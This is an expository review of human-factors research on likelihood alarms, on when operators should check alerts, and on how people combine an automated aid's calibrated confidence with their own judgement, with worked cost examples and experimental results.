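Suppose a missed fault costs a plant €300, a needless intervention costs €60, and the operator's other work is worth €1 a second. A check that always reveals the truth then costs €1 for every second it takes. With M for the cost of a miss, F for a needless intervention and K for a check, the earlier rule is to check an alert if its probability p of being true satisfies

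$$\frac{K}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{K}{F}$$

The operator should ignore the alert below this range and act without checking above it. The range narrows as checks become more expensive and disappears when K reaches FM/(F + M), which is €50 here. The table shows the rule for a system in which 80% of alarms and 15% of warnings are true.

| Time for a check | Probabilities worth checking | Alarms | Warnings |
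|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 2% to 90% | Check | Check |
| 30 seconds | 10% to 50% | Act | Check |
| 48 seconds | 16% to 20% | Act | Ignore |

Only the 30-second check produces the promised division of labour. If a check takes six seconds, the operator should check everything, as with a two-state alarm. If it takes 48 seconds, the warnings aren't worth the interruption.

The best response can also change during a shift. If the other work becomes worth €2 a second at a busy time, a 30-second check costs €60, and the operator should ignore warnings instead of checking them.

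### Checking containers in Berlin

Wiczorek and Manzey tested the idea with 60 participants in the simulated chemical plant used in the other Berlin experiments. Participants earned 1.5 points for each correct order of supplies and lost two points for each wrong decision about a container. A new container arrived every eight seconds. Half of the participants had a two-state alarm and half had a three-level one, and in each half some could click a "check" button. The button opened a picture with 15 green marks if the container was sound and 16 if it was faulty, so a correct count gave the right answer.

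Participants first practised on 60 containers and heard a sound after each wrong decision. In the main block of 100 containers, each system gave 68 alerts, which the three-level system divided into 16 alarms and 52 warnings. The shares of the two-state system's alerts and the three-level system's warnings that were true are estimates. They assume that 30 containers were faulty and that 29 of these triggered an alert.

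| | Two-state alerts | Likelihood alarms | Likelihood warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share true | about 43% | 88% | about 29% |
| No check available: acted | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Check available: checked | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Check available: acted without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |

Without the check button, people with the likelihood alarm made significantly fewer wrong decisions. Wiczorek and Manzey write that both kinds of error fell, but the response rates suggest that only needless repairs did, from about 27 with the two-state alarm to about 13 with the likelihood alarm. Misses went from about 10 to about 11. The likelihood alarm apparently prevented needless repairs without helping people catch more faults, because they ignored most of its warnings, which included about half of the faults.

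With the button, both groups made far fewer wrong decisions, and the type of alarm no longer affected how many they made. The likelihood alarm reduced checking only a little: based on the rates in the table, there were about 54 checks per 100 containers, compared with 63 for the two-state alarm. Even someone who never checked an alarm would have saved only 16 checks, because three quarters of the alerts were warnings. Lowering the upper threshold would turn more warnings into alarms, but those alarms would be less reliable.

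People with the likelihood alarm also completed more orders, whether or not they could check. Wiczorek and Manzey attribute this to the time and attention the alarm saved them. They also conclude that checking reduced the number of orders only for people with the two-state alarm, but their test of whether the effect of checking differed between the alarms was far from significant (F = 0.35). In the later Berlin experiment by Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, which had no check button, people did the same arithmetic equally well with two, three and four alarm levels. The benefit for the second task is therefore less certain than the change in how people respond to alerts.

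If an order took ten seconds, checking the warnings probably roughly broke even, and people who also checked the alarms were probably losing points. Acting on an alarm without looking lost 0.25 points on average, so checking one was worthwhile only if it took less than about 1.7 seconds. Ignoring a warning lost about 0.58 points, so checking one was worthwhile only if it took less than about four seconds. Counting 15 or 16 marks probably takes a few seconds.

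Trust was higher with the likelihood alarm than with the two-state alarm, and higher with the button than without it. Among people who could check, however, trust in the two-state alarm rose slightly during the experiment while trust in the likelihood alarm fell. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people with the likelihood alarm mostly checked warnings, so most of the alerts they checked were false. Trust may therefore fall because of which alerts people check, even if the system works as well as before.

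### Deciding whether to look

In some experiments, participants responded to an alert by checking the data. Bustamante and Bliss had 30 students control a simulated aircraft's flight and fuel on one screen while a second screen, turned 90 degrees away, gave engine alerts. To see the engine's temperature and oil pressure, a student had to leave the flying tasks and press a key. Each 30-minute session had 100 alerts, of which 18 were true. The likelihood alarm divided them into a group of 16, of which 88% were true, and a group of 84, of which 5% were true.

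| | Two-state alarm | Likelihood alarm |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts checked | 56% | 80% |
| False alerts checked | 54% | 27% |
| All alerts checked | 54% | 37% |

Ignoring the time lost from flying, the points students could earn made an alert worth checking if it was more than about 14% likely to be true. The best policy was therefore to check every alert from the two-state alarm, but only upper-level alerts from the likelihood alarm. This would have earned 54 points with the two-state alarm and 110 with the likelihood alarm. The students' actual checking rates would have earned about 44 and 92, assuming they handled every engine correctly after checking.

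Students checked 51% of alerts when the flying was easy and 40% when it was hard. The likelihood alarm's advantage for true alerts was larger when the flying was hard, consistent with Sorkin and colleagues' 1988 findings. Bustamante's 2005 master's thesis, *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, apparently describes the same experiment. It also reports that students monitored the engines significantly better with the likelihood alarm.

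Part of the effect may have come from the upper-level signal seeming more urgent. That signal was a red circle with the word "DANGER" and a high-pitched tone, while the lower level and the two-state alarm shared a yellow "WARNING" and a low tone. Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier work in which reliability mattered more than apparent urgency, but they did not separate the two.

Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, tested whether the benefit depends on how common faults are. Their 40 students also flew a simulated aircraft and chose which engine alerts to look into. When the probability of a malfunction was 10%, their accuracy was .77 with a likelihood alarm and .51 with a two-state alarm, on a scale where .5 is chance. When the probability was 90%, accuracy was .50 with both alarms. Almost everyone then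 looked into every alert, which was sensible because nearly all were true, but it meant their choices didn't separate true alerts from false ones.

The score of .51 was also almost inevitable. True and false alerts from a two-state alarm look the same, so nobody can choose between them better than chance before checking. The comparison shows that people use the extra information in a graded alert to decide where to look. Clark and Bustamante did not measure whether people make better decisions after looking.

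### When a check leaves some doubt

Participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment could check with certainty whether an alarm was correct, but real instruments often leave some doubt. In a 2008 experiment by Bustamante, which they describe, people with a two-state alarm did better when they could also check gauges, but people with a likelihood alarm did not. The gauges still left at least a 12% chance of error. Wiczorek and Manzey suspect that the likelihood alarm had already given people enough information to make the extra effort seem unnecessary.

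Suppose a check is right 88% of the time, and acting on a false alert is as bad as ignoring a true one. An operator who always follows the check makes 12 errors per 100 alerts. With the alert reliabilities from Bustamante and Bliss' experiment, ignoring every two-state alert produces 18 errors per 100, so the check helps. Acting on every upper-level alert produces 12, so the check adds nothing. Ignoring every lower-level alert produces five, so following the check would increase errors.

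If a miss is much worse than a needless intervention, an imperfect check can still be valuable for the warnings. Let h be the share of true alerts that the check confirms and f the share of false alerts that it wrongly confirms. For an alert that the operator would otherwise ignore, a check pays when

$$p\,h\,M - (1-p)\,f\,F > K$$

In the plant where a miss costs €300 and an intervention costs €60, a perfect check of a warning is worth up to €45, or 45 seconds of other work. A check that is right 88% of the time is worth up to about 33 seconds, and one that is right 70% of the time is worth only about 16. If either check takes 30 seconds, the operator should use the first but not the second.

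In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) had 60 students at the University of Idaho run a simulated water-heating process while watching for two faults, a broken steam line and a ruptured steam generator tube. After an alert, the students could open the fault's indicators to check it, but the indicators for the tube were misleading when both faults occurred together. In the two-state system, half of the alerts were true. The three-state system divided its alerts into alarms that were 90% true and warnings that were 10% true.

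This experiment also measured the final diagnosis, again on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Two-state alarm | Three-state alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Steam line: choosing which alerts to look into | .47 | .92 |
| Steam line: final diagnosis | .92 | .97 |
| Tube: final diagnosis | .66 | .76 |

The large advantage in choosing where to look shrank to .05 in the final diagnosis of the steam line, because a reliable check corrected most mistakes in either case. The advantage in diagnosis was larger for the tube, where the indicators could mislead and the alert level gave students a second source of evidence. A designer can preserve this benefit by keeping the alert level visible beside the raw data while the operator checks them.

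Operators who skip a check can also miss information about something else. Ragsdale and colleagues report that some students did not check the steam line after a warning, and so did not know whether they could trust the tube's indicators. The evidence is muddled, because they describe this problem for students with a three-state alarm on the steam line and a two-state alarm on the tube, but the drop to chance performance they report occurred with the opposite pairing. Still, if one instrument shows whether another can be trusted, checking it is more valuable than the probability of its own fault implies.

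### Why a third level did not help the pilots

In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick and could always check an alert against a traffic display in the corner of the screen. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots clicked on any that they judged to be on a conflicting course. Alerts either lit up the border of the display or came as a synthetic voice. Each experiment had 12 pilots, who used both two-state and three-level alerts.

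The third level brought no overall benefit and worsened performance in some respects. In the experiment with the higher threshold, tracking errors were about 7% larger with three levels than with two, mainly when the alerts were visual. In the experiment with the lower threshold, pilots detected conflicts less accurately with three levels when the tracking was difficult.

Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this was a test of likelihood alarms, because the levels showed how far away another aircraft would pass. They consider the system more like a collision warning that shows urgency. The objection is partly right, because Wickens and Colcombe expected the levels to show pilots the "severity" of a threat, and a pilot could reasonably take an amber border to mean that an aircraft would pass at a slightly safer distance.

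But the levels did differ in likelihood, since conflicts were much more common at the top level than at the middle one and rarest when the alarm was silent. A pilot who learned how common they were at each level could have used the levels as Wiczorek and Manzey's participants used theirs. The distances therefore don't fully explain the lack of benefit.

The placement of the levels explains it better. The top level was hardly more reliable than the two-state alert, so it gave pilots little reason to skip a check. In the experiment where tracking suffered, the three-level system also interrupted pilots more often, alerting them to 58 of 83 aircraft, compared with 46 of 80 for the two-state system. With the lower threshold, the two systems alerted pilots at similar rates (62 of 83 and 58 of 80), and tracking was not significantly worse with three levels.

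Checking was also hardest where pilots needed it most, because the warnings covered the borderline aircraft. Telling a three-mile pass from a four-mile one on a small display takes a long look, and waiting for the aircraft to come closer takes even longer. A designer who tests a check only on obvious cases will underestimate how long it takes to check warnings, which are mostly borderline cases.

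Lowering the threshold helped the second task more than adding a level did. Average tracking error fell by about 11% between the experiments, although the alerts became more frequent. Wickens and Colcombe attribute this to fewer misses, which let pilots spend less time watching the traffic display while the system was silent. The comparison is between two groups of 12 pilots, so some of the difference could be chance. The result still suggests that a graded system should keep misses rare, since an operator who has to keep checking while the system is silent gains little from skipping a few checks after alarms.

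With the higher threshold, spoken alerts made pilots more accurate at detecting conflicts and did not disturb their tracking. With the lower threshold, when alerts were more frequent, they seemed to interfere slightly with tracking. Speech may therefore suit alarms, while a quiet visual signal may be enough for warnings that can wait.

### People keep checking when it doesn't pay

People may keep checking alarms even when the checks aren't worth making. Schuler's University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), used the drone task from Du and colleagues' experiment, in which people had to leave the joystick task to look at the photographs. The 125 students had two-state alarms, and the share of alerts that were true differed across five groups, from 18% to 67%. The students received no figures about the alarm but got feedback after each of 100 trials.

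Schuler estimated that students lost 3.97 points in tracking each time they checked. A correct detection earned at most five points, so K was 3.97 while M and F were both 5. Under the rule for checking, p would have to be both above 79% and below 21%, which is impossible, so students should never have checked. The best policy was to act on every alert if more than half were true and to ignore them all otherwise.

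In the first 25 trials, the groups checked between 63% and 85% of alerts on average. In the last 25, they checked between 40% and 65%, and 45 of the 125 students checked at least 90% of them. Scores rose as checking declined, although practice at tracking must also have helped.

The estimate that a check loses 3.97 points is probably somewhat too high, because it compares trials with and without a check, and later trials had both fewer checks and better tracking. But a check can gain at most 2.5 points here, when an alert is equally likely to be true or false. No check would raise the score unless the true loss were more than a third below the estimate.

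The way students' checking varied with the share of true alerts was more sensible than how much they checked overall. In the first quarter, they checked most often in the group where 46% of alerts were true, close to where checking is most useful. Schuler describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues that also offered a check, in which checking peaked where 30% of alerts were true. Both kinds of error carried the same penalty in those experiments, so the peak should have been at 50%. Participants may have considered a miss worse than its penalty implied, although the experiments tested only five widely spaced percentages of true alerts.

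Schuler also combined results from 22 studies in which people had a second task. When alerts were more reliable, people checked them less often and more often acted on them without checking. The two rates were equal when about 70% of alerts were true. This estimate is rough because the data on checking come from only three articles, but it is consistent with the Berlin results, in which people checked 92% of alerts when about 43% were true and only 37% when 88% were true.

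Telling people how reliable the alarm is may speed up learning without changing how they eventually respond. In another of Schuler's experiments, 78 students used an alarm whose alerts were true 67% of the time, and were told this as a percentage, as a count or not at all. Those who got figures settled sooner into acting on alerts without checking them, but by the last quarter all three groups did so for about 56% of alerts, and their total scores did not differ significantly. Counts led more people to rely on the alarm's silence. Ten of the 26 people who saw counts relied on nearly every silence in the last quarter, compared with five who saw percentages and four who saw no figures.

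### What to measure before setting the levels

A designer can measure how long a check takes by having operators check alerts at random moments during their normal work. The measurement should run from the alert until they are back to their usual pace, because finding the right screen and resuming the old task can take longer than reading the data. Random timing avoids the weakness in the Michigan estimate, where people chose when to check.

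Designers can measure how reliably operators can tell whether an alarm is true by having them judge recorded cases whose true state is known, using only the data they would see on the job. The recordings should come from the alarm level being tested. A warning level, for example, consists mostly of borderline cases, and an operator who judges 95% of all cases correctly may get only 70% of the borderline ones right.

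The value of the interrupted work is harder to measure, but a rough figure is often enough. In the plant example, a 30-second check of a 15% warning is worthwhile as long as the other work is worth less than €1.50 a second. The designer only has to ask whether the work is usually worth less than that, and when it is worth more. If it is nearly always worth more, making the check faster may help more than moving a threshold. Putting the relevant readings next to the alert could cut the check to ten seconds, which would make it worthwhile until the other work was worth €4.50 a second.

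Thresholds that suit average conditions can fail at busy times. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them, even when checking took more effort, but they ignored more when their other task became harder. In a process plant, a major upset brings more alarms and more urgent work at the same time. If safety depends on someone checking the alarms, the plant needs a second person during upsets or a way to delay alarms that can safely wait.

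## How people combine the machine's confidence with their own judgement

Radiologists who read a scan alongside an AI system's opinion have their own evidence, as do security officers looking at an X-ray image. They can check the alert without interrupting other work, but they have to decide how much weight to give the machine's confidence, especially when it conflicts with what they see. In several experiments, people did this so poorly that the machine alone would have made better decisions.

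### The best possible combination

In 1994, Sorkin and Dai worked out how an ideal group would combine its members' evidence, and the same mathematics applies to a person and a machine. Suppose both judge whether a picture contains more orange or more blue, and the two colours are equally common. Let x be the strength of a source's evidence for orange, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two humps. If the sources make independent errors, their odds multiply, so the logarithms of the odds add up:

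$$\ln(\text{odds of orange}) = d'_{\text{human}}\,x_{\text{human}} + d'_{\text{machine}}\,x_{\text{machine}}$$

Each source's evidence therefore gets a weight equal to its sensitivity. For example, a person might have a d′ of 2 and a machine a d′ of 3. If the person's evidence points to blue by one standard deviation and the machine's points to orange by half a standard deviation, the weighted sum is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. This means a 62% chance of blue, so the person should overrule the machine. If the machine's evidence points to orange by a full standard deviation, the sum is +1, and the person should accept the machine's answer.

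For orange and blue pictures, the average sums lie $d'^2_{\text{human}} + d'^2_{\text{machine}}$ apart, and their standard deviation is the square root of that quantity. The joint sensitivity is therefore

$$d'_{\text{joint}} = \sqrt{d'^2_{\text{human}} + d'^2_{\text{machine}}} = \sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.6$$

The person alone would be right 84% of the time, the machine 93% and the ideal pair 96%. The exact weights matter little, since giving both sources equal weight still yields a d′ of (2 + 3)/√2, or 3.5.

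Shared errors matter more. If r is the correlation between the errors in the two sources' evidence, the best possible result is

$$d'_{\text{joint}} = \sqrt{\frac{d'^2_{\text{human}} + d'^2_{\text{machine}} - 2r\,d'_{\text{human}}\,d'_{\text{machine}}}{1-r^2}}$$

For the same person and machine, a correlation of .3 lowers the joint d′ to 3.2. At a correlation of two thirds, the joint d′ is exactly 3, the same as the machine's alone, so the person adds nothing. An experiment that compared correlated with uncorrelated readings found no difference in how efficiently people used an aid, so correlation seems to have reduced the information available to them but not how well they used it. In an older experiment with an automated alarm, the joint sensitivity of person and alarm fell as the information they monitored became more similar, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.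 A designer may therefore gain more from giving the machine a different sensor than from refining its confidence display.

### How far people fall short

In their 2017 experiments, Bartlett and McCarley compared people with this ideal. Participants sorted pictures of random dots by their dominant colour, which about 52% of the dots shared. They judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. They knew the 93% figure and learned after every picture whether they had been right. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a colour and the strength of its evidence, for instance "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour.

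The aid raised people's sensitivity (d′) by .48 in the first experiment and .58 in the third when it showed its confidence as a number, and by .55 when it didn't. Each of the three experiments had 36 people after exclusions. Across them, the sensitivity of person and aid together was about 1.0 below that of an ideal user who takes the strength of the evidence into account. People got about 90% of the pictures right with the aid's help, but the aid was right more often, so they would have made fewer errors by copying its answers.

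Bartlett and McCarley also compared these results with simpler strategies. The third column of the table shows what each strategy would achieve for a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3, neither biased towards a colour. The last column shows how far each strategy's predictions for the actual participants were from their pooled results.

| Strategy | What the person does | Joint d′ | Prediction minus result |
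|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Weights each source by its sensitivity | 3.6 | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Gives both sources the same weight | 3.5 | +.92 |
| Ideal contingent criterion | Shifts their own threshold by the right amount after the aid's answer | 3.3 | +.69 |
| Either is enough | Answers "orange" if either source does | 3.1 | +.46 |
| Better source decides | Always follows whichever is more sensitive | 3.0 | +.29 |
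| Probability matching | Follows the aid 93% of the time and their own view otherwise | 2.9 | +.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | 2.4 | −.27 |

Probability matching comes closest, but it predicts the wrong kinds of mistake. Someone who follows the aid 93% of the time, regardless of what they see, will accept about 94% of its wrong answers and nearly all of its right ones. Participants moved their thresholds only about half as far as the ideal. For a person with a d′ of 2, that means accepting about a third of the wrong answers and rejecting about 6% of the right ones. Right answers were 14 times as common as wrong ones, so rejecting a few of them offset much of the benefit of catching the aid's errors. The two patterns produce similar sensitivity, but the response bias (how far people lean towards a colour after the aid has named it) shows that participants weren't matching.

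A model in which people shift their thresholds too little fitted the data about as well as one in which they defer to the aid at random in some share of disagreements. For the deferring model to fit, that share had to range evenly from none to all across participants, which Bartlett and McCarley found implausible. Someone who shifts a threshold will also overrule the aid when the picture looks clearly blue, whereas someone who defers at random is as likely to defer on a clear picture as on a doubtful one.

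Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues later varied the difficulty of a similar task with numerical readings. In *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the best-fitting account was a mixture in which people shift their thresholds on some trials and defer to the machine on others. If so, teaching people to give the machine more weight would correct only part of the problem, because they would still switch between strategies.

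People fall furthest below the ideal when the machine could help them most. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people worked with aids of different reliability on tasks of different difficulty, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids with 85% and 96% reliability helped people but one with 60% did not. People came closer to the ideal with the poorer aid, but Bartlett points out that this is not much of an achievement, since the ideal way to use a worthless aid is to ignore it.

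People don't seem to use better strategies when the task is more realistic. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people searching X-ray images did far worse relative to the ideal than people judging dots, and their results were closest to what they would have got by settling disagreements with the aid by coin flip. The problem also seems partly specific to machines. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people combined their judgements substantially more efficiently than people working with an aid.

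### A rule simple enough to use

Participants may not have used the number because they could not interpret it. They were told only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Multiplying the number by the aid's d′ of 3 gives the logarithm of the odds, so "Orange 2.14" meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, and "Orange 0.3" meant a 71% chance. But this explanation is incomplete, since the later experiments on cue formats also tried likelihood ratios and confidence ratings without much success.

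Participants did not need to calculate odds to do well. Bartlett and McCarley suggest following the aid when its number is high and ignoring it otherwise. With this rule and a cut-off of 0.6, a person who is right 84% of the time alone would get 95.6% of the pictures right, almost as many as the ideal user. Nobody told participants about such a cut-off, and Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people ignored the number to save effort. A designer could build the rule into the display, with a message such as "decide for yourself" whenever the aid's evidence is weak. This display would have to be tested with operators, but following it would take much less effort than weighting two sources.

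### How a calibrated number can mislead

The shortfall isn't always the operator's fault. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that even a perfectly calibrated machine can give confidence values that no policy of a kind most people would consider rational can use optimally. Under such a policy, a person who would act at one combination of their own confidence and the machine's would also act if either were higher.

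The following example gives numbers for the smallest case in their proof. An operator and a machine each judge whether a pump is faulty. Their confidence levels occur in six combinations, with 100 pumps in each. The table shows the share of pumps in each combination that are actually faulty.

| Operator's own confidence in a fault | Machine shows 40% | Machine shows 50% | Machine shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
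| Low | 20% | No cases | No cases |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | No cases |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The machine is calibrated, since 40%, 50% and 80% of the pumps in the three columns are faulty. The operator's confidence is informative too, since the share of faulty pumps rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as that confidence increases. But when the machine shows 50%, the operator should repair the pump if their own confidence is medium and leave it alone if it is high. If misses and needless repairs are equally bad, the best policy is right for 80% of the pumps. An operator who never becomes less willing to repair as either confidence rises can be right for at most 70%.

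The machine's 50% is an average over two groups that only the operator can tell apart. Calibration guarantees that the average is correct overall, but not within each group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that their constructions are stylized, though one reversed pair of cells is enough to produce the problem. The proof does not show how common such reversals are. They arise when the evidence from the two sources overlaps or interacts. They cannot occur when the sources make independent errors, as in Sorkin and Dai's formula, because the odds then multiply and the chance of a fault rises with both.

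Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. With h for the person's confidence that there is an event and m for the machine's, the two are perfectly aligned if

$$P(\text{event} \mid h, m) \le P(\text{event} \mid h', m') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } m \le m'$$

The condition is that if both the person and the machine are at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, events must be at least as common in the first group. When this holds, someone who puts more trust in higher confidence values can provably also make the best decisions. If the condition is only slightly violated, the loss is small.

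Multicalibration, which here means calibrating the machine separately for each level of the operator's confidence, is one way to achieve alignment. The operator enters a confidence level before seeing the machine's number. If the operator enters "high", the display changes 50% to 20%, and if the operator enters "medium", it changes 50% to 80%. Following the corrected number gives the right answer for 80% of the pumps. This method adds a step to every decision, and the developers need enough labelled cases at every level of operator confidence.

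### Whether alignment makes much difference

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the theory on existing data from 471 Americans, who judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and people's incomes before and after seeing an AI's confidence. Seeing the AI's confidence improved people's judgements on all four tasks, but they did better than the AI alone only on the cities, where alignment was best. That result fits the theory, but the results on the other tasks fit it less well. Alignment was worst for incomes, yet people with the AI did almost as well as the AI alone (79.9% against 80.0%, on a measure of how well ratings separate the two kinds of case). Alignment was much better for paintings, but people with the AI scored nearly five points below the AI alone.

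*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment that controlled alignment directly. The researchers recruited 703 people for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and guessed again. The AI was calibrated by design, and the researchers changed its alignment with the players by biasing which cards the players saw.

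When players' first guesses were wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. This probably overstates the effect of alignment, because the groups also differed in how much new information the AI gave them. For example, when the AI gave 60% for red but only 45% of the pile was red, players in the least aligned group had mostly seen cards that made the pile look red too, so the AI's number reinforced their mistake instead of correcting it. The best score a player could reach by trusting higher values more was also almost the same in every group, so the obstacle in the theorem can't explain the 15-point difference.

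In a cleaner test, a fourth group saw cards biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with the AI's numbers corrected by multicalibration. The largest alignment error fell from .20 to .12, and players chose the better colour about two percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been right or wrong, though the evidence for improvement after wrong guesses was weak. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect more benefit from a finer correction, but two points is a modest improvement for a method that requires people to state their confidence every time.

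Alignment might matter more for how fast people learn. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) analysed a learner who finds out the true answer after every decision. With four levels of human confidence and 12 of machine confidence, a learner who assumes nothing has to find the best response to each of 48 combinations. Under perfect alignment, the learner has to find only four thresholds, one for how high the machine's confidence must be at each level of their own. The researchers' bounds on the losses during learning then no longer depend on the number of machine confidence levels.

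In further tests on data from two earlier experiments, assuming perfect alignment still reduced the algorithms' losses when the alignment was only approximate. Because the algorithms remember every case, this analysis shows what can be learned from the information, not how quickly people would learn it. Operators may also never discover some of their misses.

### What displayed confidence does to decisions

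Zhang, Liao and Bellamy carried out an influential early test in 2020. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), they found that showing people a model's confidence helped them match their trust to its predictions but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. More recent experiments suggest this is partly because people attend to several things besides the machine's confidence.

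One factor is people's confidence in their own judgement. In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer reduced the odds of adopting conflicting advice by 42%. For someone with an even chance of switching, one more point of confidence would lower that chance to 37%. An ideal user would also switch less often when more confident, provided the confidence was justified. But the same participants became more confident after reading the AI's explanations, without becoming more accurate.

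The machine's confidence seems to have limited influence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI partners. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and its effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

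If people underweight the machine's confidence, exaggerating it might help. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a 2022 study in which people became more accurate when the AI reported more confidence than was warranted. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A person who gives the logarithm of the machine's odds only half the weight it deserves would respond correctly to a 93% chance if the display showed 99.4%. By contrast, in the two experiments of *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people used less of an underconfident AI's good advice, so their accuracy improved less.

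Still, exaggerating the machine's confidence is a poor design for an alarm, because the right amount of exaggeration differs between operators. An operator who already gives the machine the right weight would accept too many of its errors. Operators may also stop believing the display if they notice that "99%" alerts are false 7% of the time. Displaying the calibrated number and showing what it implies for the decision is safer.

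### Self-confidence that drifts towards the machine's

Combining a person's opinion with a machine's works only if the two stay separate. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether other people earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, while people working alone were right about 64% of the time.

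During the second stage, people's confidence in their own first answers moved towards the AI's average confidence. In the third stage, after the AI was gone, it was still closer to that average than at the start. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so their confidence rose while their accuracy stayed the same, which made their calibration worse. In the first stage, more accurate people had been slightly more confident (r = .17), but in the later stages this correlation was close to zero.

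Inflated self-confidence does harm when the operator and the machine disagree. Suppose the operator is right 60% of the time and the machine 80%. If their errors are independent and the two possible answers are equally common, the machine is right in 73% of their disagreements. But an operator whose self-confidence has risen to 80% will consider both answers equally likely to be right. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that participants with poorer calibration rejected correct advice more often and made less accurate final decisions.

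Li and colleagues point out that some confident people became less confident while unconfident people became more so, and take this as evidence that the AI drew both towards its own level of confidence. But extreme ratings also tend to become less extreme when people repeat a task, and the experiment had no group that worked through all 120 cases without an AI, so there is some doubt about the cause. The drift was smaller when people learned after each case whether they had been right, which fits the idea that they otherwise borrowed their confidence from the AI.

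### Training people with a cautious machine

This influence may have a good use. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with feedback, then with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and then took a test with neither. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected, mostly extreme probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts.

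Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error (the calibration part of the Brier score) fell from about .063 to .041, while the other groups' hardly changed. Based on this group's overall pattern of overconfidence, an answer of 95% corresponded to a real chance of about 70% before training and about 83% afterwards. The group did not become better than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones, so its members seem mainly to have learned to give less extreme answers.

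This result is encouraging because earlier calibration training usually needed an instructor and many trials per person. But the test measured people's own estimates, not how well they later combined them with a machine's advice. The result also conflicts with what operators need at work, where an underconfident display leads people to ignore good advice. If the method proves useful for operators, it would be better to use the underconfident display only in training and switch to a calibrated one for actual work.

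### Feedback and deciding first

Bartlett and McCarley's participants were told the right answer after every picture, and in the third experiment they also won or lost five points each time. The points brought no credible improvement. People learn slowly from this kind of feedback because only disagreements show whether they or the aid is more often right. If a person is right 84% of the time and an aid 93% of the time, they will disagree on about 20 of 100 pictures, and the aid will be right on about 15 of those. To notice this, participants would have had to count the disagreements separately. Software could keep that count and report that "you and the aid disagreed 20 times, and it was right in 15", though none of these experiments tested such a message.

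There is little evidence that asking operators to commit to a judgement before they see the machine's advice protects their independence. Bartlett and McCarley cite an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues (2006) in which people depended on an aid to a similar degree whether its cue came before or after the evidence. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people always gave their own answer and confidence first, but their confidence still drifted. Answering first protects a judgement from the machine's advice on that case, but advice on earlier cases can still influence it.

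Recording an operator's first judgement also lets an employer measure how good operators are without the machine, and multicalibration requires it. Software could then combine the operator's judgement with the machine's, which would avoid people weighting them badly. In a version of the task by Li and colleagues, the computer chose whichever answer came with more confidence. The result therefore depended heavily on honest self-assessment, and pairs with a poorly calibrated person were less accurate (r = −.43). A better program would first correct each operator's stated confidence against their past results.

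### Letting the machine decide

The results so far make a fair case for removing the person. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did worse with an aid than the better of the two, person or aid, did alone, by .29 in d′. In three of the four tasks that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined, the AI alone did better than people with its help. If operators always combine evidence this badly, asking them to approve each decision makes the decisions worse.

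Dividing the cases between the aid and a person could work better than either extreme. In the dot task, the aid could decide alone whenever its evidence was stronger than 0.6, which covers 83% of the pictures, and pass the rest to a person without showing its answer. This is the earlier cut-off rule, but applied by software. If the person is right about 84% of the pictures they receive, there would be 44 errors in 1,000 pictures, compared with 67 for the aid alone and about 100 for the participants who saw every picture with the aid's answer.

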